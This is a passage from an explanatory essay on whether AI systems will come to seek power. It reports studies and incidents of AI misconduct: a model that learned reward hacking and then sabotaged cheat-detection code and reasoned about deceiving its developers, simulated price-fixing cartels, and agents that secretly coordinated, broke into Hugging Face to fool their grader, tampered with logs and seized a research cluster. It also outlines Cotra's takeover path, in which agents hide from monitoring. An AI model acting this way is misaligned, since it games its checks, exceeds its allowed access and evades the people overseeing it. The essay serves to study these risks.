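Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist quoted in the essay, thinks an AI would need something like a living body to care about its survival, because an animal must maintain itself and a language model doesn't have to. Heylighen also points out this difference. According to the essay, survival could therefore never be merely a subgoal. But a machine can act to keep itself running without caring about anything, even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires. Melanie Mitchell, who rejects Hinton's argument, acknowledges in the same essay that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was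 only playing a role.

### From cheating to sabotage

Training can also produce misconduct that nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that makes the tests pass even though it doesn't solve the problem. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating worked.

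The model's behaviour on quite different tests got worse at about the same time as it learned to cheat, although the training had rewarded only the cheating. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. It also reasoned about deceiving its developers when asked about its goals.

The researchers then changed a single feature of the training by telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. It earned its reward in the same way in both versions, so success at cheating cannot by itself explain why the misconduct spread. Whether cheating counted as breaking the rules seems to have mattered. One plausible explanation is that human writing associates one kind of dishonesty with others, so a model trained to break rules comes to behave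 more generally like a character who breaks rules.

This is a form of imitation, but it is more worrying than copying the plot of a science-fiction story, because a flaw in how developers score programming tasks could lead to sabotage elsewhere. The sabotage continued across different tasks, so it is closer to a lasting disposition than anything in the shutdown tests, though it does not amount to a desire for power.

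### Newer models

Tests of more recent models have given conflicting results. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage a vending-machine business. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that several Claude models had shown deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved, and that Claude Fable 5 had partly returned to this behaviour. In one run, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer to control prices. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*.

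With so few runs, two equally prone models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The cartels are also easy to explain as a means to the task, since a business aims to make money and controlling prices helps it do so.

Anthropic's own assessments are more favourable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, rates the risk from misalignment in Fable 5 as very low and finds no new cause for concern in Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 engages in risky behaviour on its own initiative less than Sonnet 4.6 did. These are broad ratings by the developer, and a model could receive them and still fix prices in a simulated market.

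METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives little weight to staged demonstrations and looks for misconduct in ordinary use. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

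### The Hugging Face attack

A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first-hand accounts describe something much larger than Jerry Kaplan's version, which involves a single model.

OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities. In each task, an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

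OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI and reported it to law enforcement, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

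Most of the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed that the program marking their work would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

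| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marking program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords and systems that the group could share | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and what an agent writes is evidence of its motive, not proof.

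### Was it power-seeking?

This behavior was power-seeking by the definition used in this debate. Without being told to, the agents sought passwords and control of servers, which are useful for many purposes, and they did so as a means to something else. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, though these made up only 22% of the test. Agents turned to the group mostly when they could not succeed by legitimate means.

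The Quanta essay had concluded three months earlier that people need not fear AI developing a will to live and tricking them to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. The attack was not an attempt to avoid shutdown, so it does not directly refute that conclusion. But it weakens the broader reassurance that models overstep only when researchers prompt them to, since OpenAI had asked for hacking but not for an attack on Hugging Face.

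Misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation for the attack, because the investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and a few refused to take part. The assignment was still badly designed, because it gave agents impossible tasks and no good way to stop. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or ask for clarification.

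Imitation may have influenced how the agents behaved. They called themselves a swarm and spoke of "permadeath", a word from video games. But OpenAI also found that forbidden probing of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced this probing. The increase points to reinforcement learning more than to stories in the model's earlier training data.

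The evidence for a survival drive is weak. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to gather information for the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own chance of success was already close to zero. This fits instrumental convergence, because survival is worth little to an agent that can no longer complete its task. Instrumental convergence less easily explains why agents helped others that had different tasks. The investigators saw no sign of free-riding, although an agent driven only by its own task would often have done better that way. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams.

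A lasting desire for power is harder to rule out, because the accident was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise its systems during the same kind of task. Adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A strong desire for power would probably be harder to suppress, although a model might still have one and act on it without those restrictions. The published evidence about motives is also incomplete, because the independent investigators studied only the period up to July 13. Agents went on to gain full administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster by July 19.

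Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident was a serious warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would start by running secretly inside an AI company. They would hide from its monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its research as people handed over more of the work. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), another investigator, reports that the agents in July only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They tampered with records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the marking program. Cotra worries that the same methods would work against people.

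A reader of Cotra's essay suggested more simply that the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information became useful ways to do it. This is probably right, but it does not answer Cotra's concern. The tasks lasted days at most, so the agents had little use for lasting power. An agent running a company for years would have more use for it, even if its desire for power were no greater.

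METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make those groups very hard to remove. It expected that to change substantially within months.

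## Why would competition favour AI systems that seek power?

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler. Butler argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. People keep improving the machines that serve them best and spend more and more of their lives tending them, so he thought machines would eventually rule the world without wanting to. "Ambition will never torture them," he wrote. He expected people to live as horses and dogs do now, probably in some comfort, but he still recommended destroying every machine immediately.

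Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that unless people program very general AI systems correctly, natural selection will favour those that "prioritize their own survival above all else". *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes him from a 2023 Guardian film of conversations held between 2016 and 2019.

Sutskever's "unless" makes an exception for systems that are programmed correctly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks correct programming is not enough, because a careful developer cannot stop a careless one from releasing a system that competes better. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in the development of AI.

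"Selfish" here has the evolutionary meaning of spreading one's own kind at others' expense, intentionally or not. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. A gene that made a lion kind to all cubs would soon become rare, because lions with that gene would leave fewer cubs of their own, whether or not any lion understood this.

### What selection needs, and how fast it works

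Hendrycks expects AI systems to keep meeting Lewontin's three conditions. An army, a hospital and an advertising agency will each want a model adapted to its own work, so there will be many different systems. AI systems inherit traits more loosely than animals do. Developers fine-tune old models, train new ones on the output of old ones, and reuse designs that worked. They also imitate their rivals. For example, Microsoft built its Edge browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome, which had driven out Microsoft's own Internet Explorer. People choose which systems to copy, but Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines their choices.

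How quickly a trait spreads under these conditions follows from an equation that George Price published in 1970. In words, the change in a trait's average from one round of copying to the next has two parts. One is the effect of selection, which depends on how closely the trait goes with leaving more copies. The other is the effect of copies differing from their originals. In symbols:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

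Here *zᵢ* is how much of the trait system *i* has, *wᵢ* is how many copies it leaves, and Δ*zᵢ* is how much those copies differ from it in the trait, on average. A bar and E both mean an average over all the systems, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average amount of the trait. The covariance, Cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose 10% of AI systems have some trait, and each of them leaves 1.1 copies per round on average, while each of the others leaves 1. We score the trait as 1 if a system has it and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that copies match their originals, so the last term is zero. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average number of copies is 1.01. The share with the trait therefore rises by 0.009/1.01, from 10% to about 10.9%. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 9 and grows by 10% each round,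 so it reaches 1 to 1 after about 23 rounds and 99 to 1 after about 71.

A small advantage is therefore enough, given time, and how much time depends on the length of a round. The trait takes most of a human lifetime to reach 99% if each round is a yearly product release, but ten weeks if each round is a day. Hendrycks expects very short rounds, because software can change its own code thousands of times an hour, and he imagines millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime. But selection cannot run faster than the test that separates good versions from bad ones. If versions are judged on three months of profit, it takes three months to find the better one, however often the code changes. Very fast selection is more plausible where a computer can score the result at once, as in a simulated battle.

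The last term of the equation can also cancel the first. Suppose developers inspect the copies and remove the trait from a fixed fraction of those that have it. Removing it from 1 in 20 would hold it at 45% of the population, and removing it from 1 in 11 would eventually eliminate it. So a 10% advantage is not hard to overcome if developers can recognise the trait and want to remove it. Hendrycks doubts both conditions, because a deceptive system may hide the trait and a company that profits from the trait has little reason to look for it.

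He also writes that natural selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, and that only its intensity is uncertain. He expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, vary a great deal and face fierce competition. But this guarantees only that some trait will spread, not that power-seeking will. Price's equation applies equally to gentleness, honesty and the colour of a company's logo. As with Spiegelman's RNA, a trait's covariance with copying depends on the surroundings. The case for expecting power-seeking machines therefore depends on which traits companies and armies reward.

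### Why companies and armies would hand over control

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive with a new AI assistant. It drafts emails and suggests purchases so well that the executive gives it the whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts. After months without a mistake, the executive checks its work less often. Rivals that check even less are pulling ahead, so the executive also hands over the design of the next product and the marketing campaign. Eventually the job of chief executive is little more than a title, though the assistant has done nothing to bring this about except work well.

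Hendrycks expects nations to behave in the same way. He assumes that computer hardware runs about a million times faster than neurons, so a machine could do 11 days of human thinking in one second. This is a poor guide to how fast present models think, since producing a single word takes a vast number of processor steps. Still, requiring officers to approve every decision slows an army down, and in some kinds of fighting the slower side loses.

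Competition can favour careless companies even when carelessness destroys many of them. Suppose a company that drops its checks grows 5% a year faster than its careful rivals, but runs a 1% risk each year of a disaster that destroys it. After 50 years, about 40% of the careless companies would be gone, but each survivor would be more than eleven times the size of a careful company that started at the same size. The careless companies as a group would therefore be far ahead. If the yearly risk were 6%, the careful group would be ahead instead. A market can reward caution, but only when accidents are common enough and the damage falls on the companies that cause them. A takeover by AI would meet neither condition, because it would happen at most once and would ruin the careful companies too.

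Law can change these numbers by using fines, insurance and licences to make carelessness more expensive. Hendrycks wants regulation and cooperation between countries for this reason. The argument that people will be forced to delegate is strongest for competition between countries, where no authority can impose the same rules on both sides.

He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched 200 million moves a second using rules that its engineers had written and could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its engineers could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. OpenAI tried to stop ChatGPT, which is built on a large language model, from explaining how to make bombs and drugs, but users got it to do so within days of its release. At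 each stage, developers accepted less understanding of their systems in return for better results.

The history shows that a safety property can disappear when it limits performance. It is weaker evidence about power-seeking, since none of these programs succeeded by gaining power. Some changes also made AI easier to direct. A user can ask a language model in plain English to stop before spending any money, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

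### Why weaker constraints could win

Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law. Another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk getting caught whenever the profit exceeds the likely fine. Hendrycks expects the second agent to generally do better because it has more options. Tarsney's theorem about an agent that can do everything another agent can do, and more, rests on the same idea.

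Suppose an offence earns 10 and the fine is 50. If regulators catch one offence in ten, the expected fine is 5, so the agent has an expected gain of 5. If they catch one in four, the expected fine is 12.5, and an agent that calculates correctly will obey the law. By this calculation, an agent with fewer scruples never does worse than a more scrupulous one and sometimes does better.

This calculation leaves out how other people respond. A supplier who knows that an agent will cheat whenever cheating is profitable will demand payment in advance or take the business elsewhere. An agent that cannot cheat may win contracts for that reason. Scruples can therefore raise an AI system's fitness if customers and partners can verify them. In his essay for TIME, Hendrycks accordingly limits the claim to misconduct that is highly profitable and hard to detect, such as stealing trade secrets or deceiving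 regulators. How much misconduct fits that description depends partly on how well people can inspect AI systems.

Self-preservation might spread among AI systems even if none of them minded being switched off. Suppose that every year owners try to retire a fifth of their AI systems. They succeed with all the systems that are easy to remove, but with only half of those that have become entangled in daily business, so each year 80% of the first kind survive and 90% of the second. If entangled systems start as 10% of the total, they will make up half of it after about 19 years, even though nobody set out to build or buy systems that are hard to remove. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, partly because replacing them is risky and expensive, even though the programs do nothing to resist replacement.

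An agent that can plan could entangle itself further. Hendrycks suggests that it might persuade its owner that an easily reached off switch makes it unreliable, or make the owner's income depend on it. But his claim that people will select *against* systems that are easy to turn off needs qualifying, because the example above assumes that owners want to retire both kinds equally often. Owners may seldom have reason to retire a system that works well and stops when told, and some buyers will pay extra for a reliable off switch, as they do for good brakes.

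AI systems with more influence are more likely to be copied. An agent with more money, access and contacts can do more for its owner, so the owner keeps it and other people buy the same model. It may also be able to pressure people into adopting it. Instrumental convergence explains why gaining access would help an agent with its task, and selection explains why agents that gain access would then become more common, so the two arguments support each other. Neither depends on the agent desiring power. But an agent that hoards computing time it never uses wastes its owner's money. Competition favours power-seeking only where the power leads to more copies of the agent, either by serving the owner or by leaving the owner unable to object.

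### Would cooperation evolve as well?

Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising another ant's offspring. To assess whether selection could also produce machines that are good to people, Hendrycks goes through the main explanations of how cooperation evolves. He argues that each would benefit AI systems in their dealings with one another but leave people out.

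The simplest basis for cooperation is reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects help in return. In the standard model, helping someone who returns favours is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than the helper's loss from giving help divided by its gain from receiving it. If a machine loses 1 by doing a favour and gains 5 from a person's help, any chance above 20% is enough. If the person's help is worth only 0.5, no chance is high enough. Hendrycks expects the value of human help to fall as machines improve. He compares people to ravens, with which we rarely cooperate because they have little to offer us. A reputation for helpfulness would not protect people any better, because the machines would care about their reputation only among those whose help was worth having.

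Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, but this may not protect people from being replaced by machines. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her to operate. A machine, however, could take the money needed to support a person and run another copy of itself instead. Farmers stopped keeping horses after the tractor arrived because the feed cost more than the work was worth, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

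For now, reciprocity protects people, since AI depends on them to build chips and run power stations. Butler saw the same dependence in 1863. He thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed human help to reproduce, and he noted that people were keen to remove that need.

By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads when relatedness multiplied by the number of extra offspring the relative has is greater than the number the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal that loses one offspring by helping its siblings must enable them to have more than two extra. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Relatedness between a person and an AI system is practically zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough for kin selection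 to favour an AI system that makes sacrifices to help them.

Kin selection favours helping when the help spreads the trait that led to it, so being trained on human writing doesn't make a model kin to people in the relevant sense. A model that helps a person gets extra copies from it only if the person decides to copy the model, which is reciprocity rather than kinship. Exact copies of a model have a relatedness of 1, so selection could favour one copy sacrificing itself whenever the others gained more than it lost. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended their own runs to help others. Training for teamwork is a likelier cause than past selection among copies, but kin selection could strengthen such behaviour if it went on long enough.

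Third, selection might act on whole groups, so that groups with many cooperators defeat groups with few. Hendrycks replies that a group of AI systems would do better without people once people added nothing to it, just as a jury of adults gains nothing by admitting toddlers. He adds that competition between groups makes their members kind to each other and vicious to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their troop and merciless to other troops.

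This reply assumes that AI systems form the groups. At present, the competing groups are companies and countries, which consist largely of people. A company whose AI ruined its own staff or customers would often lose to one whose AI did not. Selection between companies could therefore favour AI systems that are loyal to their company, and this loyalty would protect the people the company needs. It would not protect anyone else, and the protection would weaken as the company needed fewer people.

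Machines clever enough to take over might also be wise enough not to, but Hendrycks says that this depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people when machines apply them, and that machines will act on them. If each assumption independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. The second assumption is less safe than it sounds, because a machine that set out to maximise pleasure might conclude that digital minds produce more of it per unit of energy than people do. A machine that followed Kant's ethics would not lie to people or kill them, but it might care little whether they flourished.

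The three assumptions are needed only if morality is supposed to follow from intelligence alone. A machine could treat people well because it had learned decent habits from human writing and training, whether or not moral truths exist. But Hendrycks's main argument applies to that machine too, because people will make fewer copies of it if its decency loses customers.

### Selfishness is not the same as seeking power

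In an appendix, Hendrycks limits his claims in ways that people who repeat the argument often leave out. He repeats that selfishness requires no intention. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody out of work is selfish in his sense, even if it has no idea what a person is. This makes the claim easier to accept but less alarming, because a power loom would count as selfish by the same standard. Even if selection favours machines that are selfish in this sense, it may not favour machines that would fight people for control.

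Hendrycks also distinguishes selfishness from power-seeking and from self-preservation. An agent that keeps everything for itself may do worse than one that uses some of its resources to create other agents that can help it. It may do better still if those agents differ slightly from it, so that a rival can't defeat them all through one weakness. Sometimes it may spread its kind most effectively by dying for them. Power can also take more resources than it brings in. Hendrycks points out that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators. Similarly, cattle far outnumber wolves because they are useful to a more powerful species.

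Hendrycks therefore replaces instrumental convergence with what he calls "fitness convergence", the idea that different lines of AI systems will come to share whatever traits help them spread, just as eyes, teeth and camouflage evolved separately in different branches of life. The two ideas can lead to opposite predictions. In the most famous example of instrumental convergence, a lone superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible has every reason to seize the planet's metal. Hendrycks thinks that such a machine would not be very fit in a population, because it would have to compete with machines that had no such obsession.

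### Why fighters do not take over completely

The biologist John Maynard Smith, working at first with George Price, developed a way to calculate how much aggression natural selection will favour. The best-known example is the hawk-dove game, in which two agents want the same resource, worth 4. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, one wins the 4 and the other is injured and loses 10, so on average each ends up 3 worse off.

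| | Average result against a hawk | Average result against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

In a population of doves, a single hawk gets 4 from every contest while the doves get 2, so hawks multiply. As they become more common, they fight each other more often and lose their advantage. When 40% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither kind spreads at the other's expense. If the share of hawks moves above or below 40%, it returns to that level. This stable share equals the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight.

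The earlier calculation, in which a trait spread to 99%, assumed that its advantage stayed the same however common it became. In the hawk-dove game, the hawks' advantage shrinks as they become more common, and they stop spreading at 40%. This partly supports Tarsney, who expected relatively little power-seeking among powerful agents that check one another. The game also supports Hendrycks's point that selection does not work for the good of the population. Everybody would get 2 if all were doves, but everybody gets 1.2 in the stable mixture.

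This reassurance depends on two assumptions. The first is that losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. An AI agent that can restore itself from a backup may lose very little, and once the loss falls below the prize's value of 4, hawks take over completely. The second is that the contestants are evenly matched. Superintelligent machines might be very careful with one another but have nothing to fear from people, just as two countries at peace may both clear their forests.

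Some writers use evolutionary game theory to argue that even a powerful machine with the wrong goals would probably not destroy or subjugate people. Animals with conflicting interests often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away while they hunt for rodents. Divers swim around jellyfish, and people mostly ignore plankton. Wiping out a rival also gets harder as the survivors hide or fight back. Greater ability would make it easier for a machine to attack people, but also easier to avoid them or trade with them. People might well hire ants to work in narrow spaces if they could talk to them. On this view, greater ability gives us no reason to expect catastrophe more often than we find it in nature.

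The point about ability is fair, because easier attack and easier avoidance have opposite effects. But we don't know how the two will balance, and the balance may not stay where it has been among animals. The examples from nature are also less encouraging if we look at creatures that live where people want to live. Boudry and Friederich report that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of mammals on Earth. Wild mammals account for the rest, although most people don't wish them harm. Some of the peaceful outcomes would still be a loss of power, even if they were not catastrophes. A well-fed cat, for example, does not decide where it lives or whether it has kittens.

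### Hinton on competing superintelligences

Geoffrey Hinton, best known in this debate for arguing that survival is a subgoal of almost any task, also made the argument from selection in a lecture at Oxford in February 2024. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, summarises Hinton as saying that competing superintelligences will undergo survival of the fittest, that the one that grabs the most resources will become the smartest, and that competition will reward the most aggressive.

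Competition between AI systems can combine selection with a feedback loop that animals lack. A wolf that eats more than its rivals does not become cleverer, but an AI system that gains computing power may, and can then gain still more. If the loop is strong enough, the first system to get ahead might leave the others too far behind to do it serious harm in a fight. The hawk-dove game would then no longer apply, and selection would end because only one competitor would be left.

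In the same lecture, Hinton said that digital intelligence does not evolve, which should make it less prone to religion and war (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024). That sounds like LeCun's position. It is compatible with his other remark if Hinton meant that machines did not evolve as we did but could still come to compete with each other.

By 2026 Hinton had shifted his argument from competition between AI systems to competition between the companies that build them. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk in New York in which he traced human tribalism to millions of years of conflict between bands of apes. He compared this to the race between companies to build the smartest AI that can do the most things, and said that it would lead to "things that aren't nice beings towards us". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus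 objected that language models are not beings at all, only interactive fiction trained to predict what real beings say. The objection matters for whether machines have experiences, but selection does not require experiences, since it acts even on RNA in a flask.

A bigger difficulty is that the two kinds of competition select for different things. Bands of apes fought each other, so hostility to outsiders could help a band directly. AI companies compete to sell capable products, and an unkind product has no obvious advantage. This competition would remove kindness only if kindness made a model less capable or more expensive. Otherwise, kindness would depend on chance or on how much effort developers put into it. Hinton himself complained in New York that companies could still make machines that care about people, but that nobody was putting much effort into it.

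## Are AI systems bred by people or left to evolve?

Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. Yet most breeds are gentle with people, because people decide which dogs reproduce and seldom choose the ones that bite. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this example. They agree that selection acts on AI systems, but they think its results depend on who does the selecting, which so far has been people.

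### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and very different processes satisfy them. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested comparing evolving populations by how Darwinian they are. He imagined a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how gradually fitness changes as a trait changes, and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Rabbits are close to a perfect case. Empires are marginal because a successful empire grows but has no offspring, and most computer viruses are marginal because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

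Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from a perfect case of natural selection. An animal gets its genes from its parents, but an AI developer can take ideas from any rival, especially one that publishes its models, so AI systems don't have clear lines of descent. Mutations are also random and mostly small, whereas engineers can replace a whole design at once and partly predict what a change will do, as aircraft designers do using aerodynamics.

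Selection can still favor a trait when lineages are tangled, because the trait can spread from one lineage to another. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which is one reason resistance to antibiotics spreads so fast in hospitals. If one company finds that its agents earn more when they can spend money without asking permission, its rivals can copy that practice without copying anything else about the agents. The practice can then spread even if no company's models replace the others.

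### Are there enough generations?

The point about design is stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists about superintelligence, made a similar point about companies and self-copying machines in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He argued that competition for limited resources is not enough for evolution to build anything complicated. Traits must also pass faithfully through many generations, and new individuals must keep replacing a large part of the population. By his figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can evolution add another gene that depends on it.

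Companies compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but they copy themselves far less faithfully than evolution by natural selection requires. A company that splits off from another may hardly resemble it, partly because the chief executive cannot be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, so does the effect of any earlier selection. Bankruptcy only removes bad companies, so people still have to design the good ones. A test that eliminates half the candidates supplies one bit of information, so ten such tests can pick out one design from 1,024, while a complicated design may take thousands of bits to specify.

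Self-copying machines might copy themselves too accurately to evolve. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal to encrypt a machine's copying instructions so that a single error would scramble them completely. The machines would then have no heritable differences for natural selection to act on. The same is true of a million exact copies of one AI model.

One reader replied that selection can do great harm without building anything complicated. Suppose tiny machines copy themselves until a built-in circuit stops them. A single mutation that breaks the circuit in one machine would let its descendants multiply without limit. Similarly, engineers and training have already given AI systems complicated abilities, such as planning and finding flaws in software, so selection only has to favour systems that lack some restraint on using them. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection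 would create a superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could make one less safe.

### Dogs, foxes and cattle

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI fully domesticated so far, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. The two philosophers expect companies to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

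The best-known experiment on breeding for behaviour supports them. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes, and in each generation he and his colleague Lyudmila Trut let only the tamest reproduce. By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for human attention and licked people as puppies do. The researchers also bred another line for aggression towards people, and those foxes grew fiercer. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Later work suggests, however, that the farmed foxes already had a few of these features.

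Boudry and Friederich accept that selection by people can produce a vicious animal as well as a tame one. They write that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to kill and still control every step of their reproduction. Domestication can also be shallow. In his summary of the paper, Boudry points out that cattle still kick when frightened, after thousands of years of breeding. He suggests that developers should perhaps aim for AI like the cow in a comic novel by Douglas Adams, which wants to be eaten. Such an AI would not object to being switched off.

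Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher have challenged the comparison with animals. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think even breeding could go wrong. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them. Developers breed AI for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over other animals.

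Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have bred chess computers for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. That is true, but a chess program can consider only chess moves, whereas greater ability could help an agent on the internet find ways to avoid control. Boudry is right that ability does not give the agent a motive to avoid control, which would have to come from somewhere else, such as its task.

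### Do breeders choose what is safe?

Belyaev could select his foxes for tameness alone because they did not have to do anything else, but AI companies need to sell their products. In the appendix to his paper, Hendrycks argues that competing breeders have much less choice than it seems. They pick whatever keeps them in business, which may not be what they would pick if they cared only about safety. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection, even though people make every decision.

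Boudry and Friederich regard the choice of label as a dispute about words. They object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it is happening, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in nature. This is a fair criticism of how he presents the argument, but his point about breeders depends on whether buyers, regulators and courts reward restraint enough to make it worth keeping, whichever label is used.

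Competition sometimes favors safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer over the decades because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich report that nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy for the amount it produces, even counting the accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

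These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. But both industries also have strict regulators, so the examples provide little evidence about what competition would do without regulation. Airline passengers also bear the risk of a crash themselves, whereas an AI agent may harm people who never bought it, as a factory may poison a river used by people who don't buy its products.

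Boudry and Friederich point out two other differences between nuclear reactors and AI. Regulators of reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can list its possible failures in advance. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use will bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders have always worked without understanding what they bred. Potato growers, for example, sometimes found that a new variety had turned poisonous, so breeding can work without much understanding but can also produce nasty surprises.

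Competition between countries is a harder case, because no passengers or regulators can hold both sides to a safety standard. Boudry answers that even a hostile government would not want weapons that might turn on it. That is surely true, but a government might accept a small risk of it to avoid losing a war, much as a country short of pilots might send them up in aircraft it would never let an airline fly.

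Müller and his colleagues add that, once a company publishes a model, thousands of users can modify it and choose the versions they like. Boudry compares these users to medieval farmers, who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He thinks their different tastes would make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish. This seems right for traits on which tastes differ, but nearly everyone who uses an agent wants it to get more done. If giving agents more access helps with that, thousands of users acting independently could still shape AI systems in the same way.

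### A market that bred bad mathematicians

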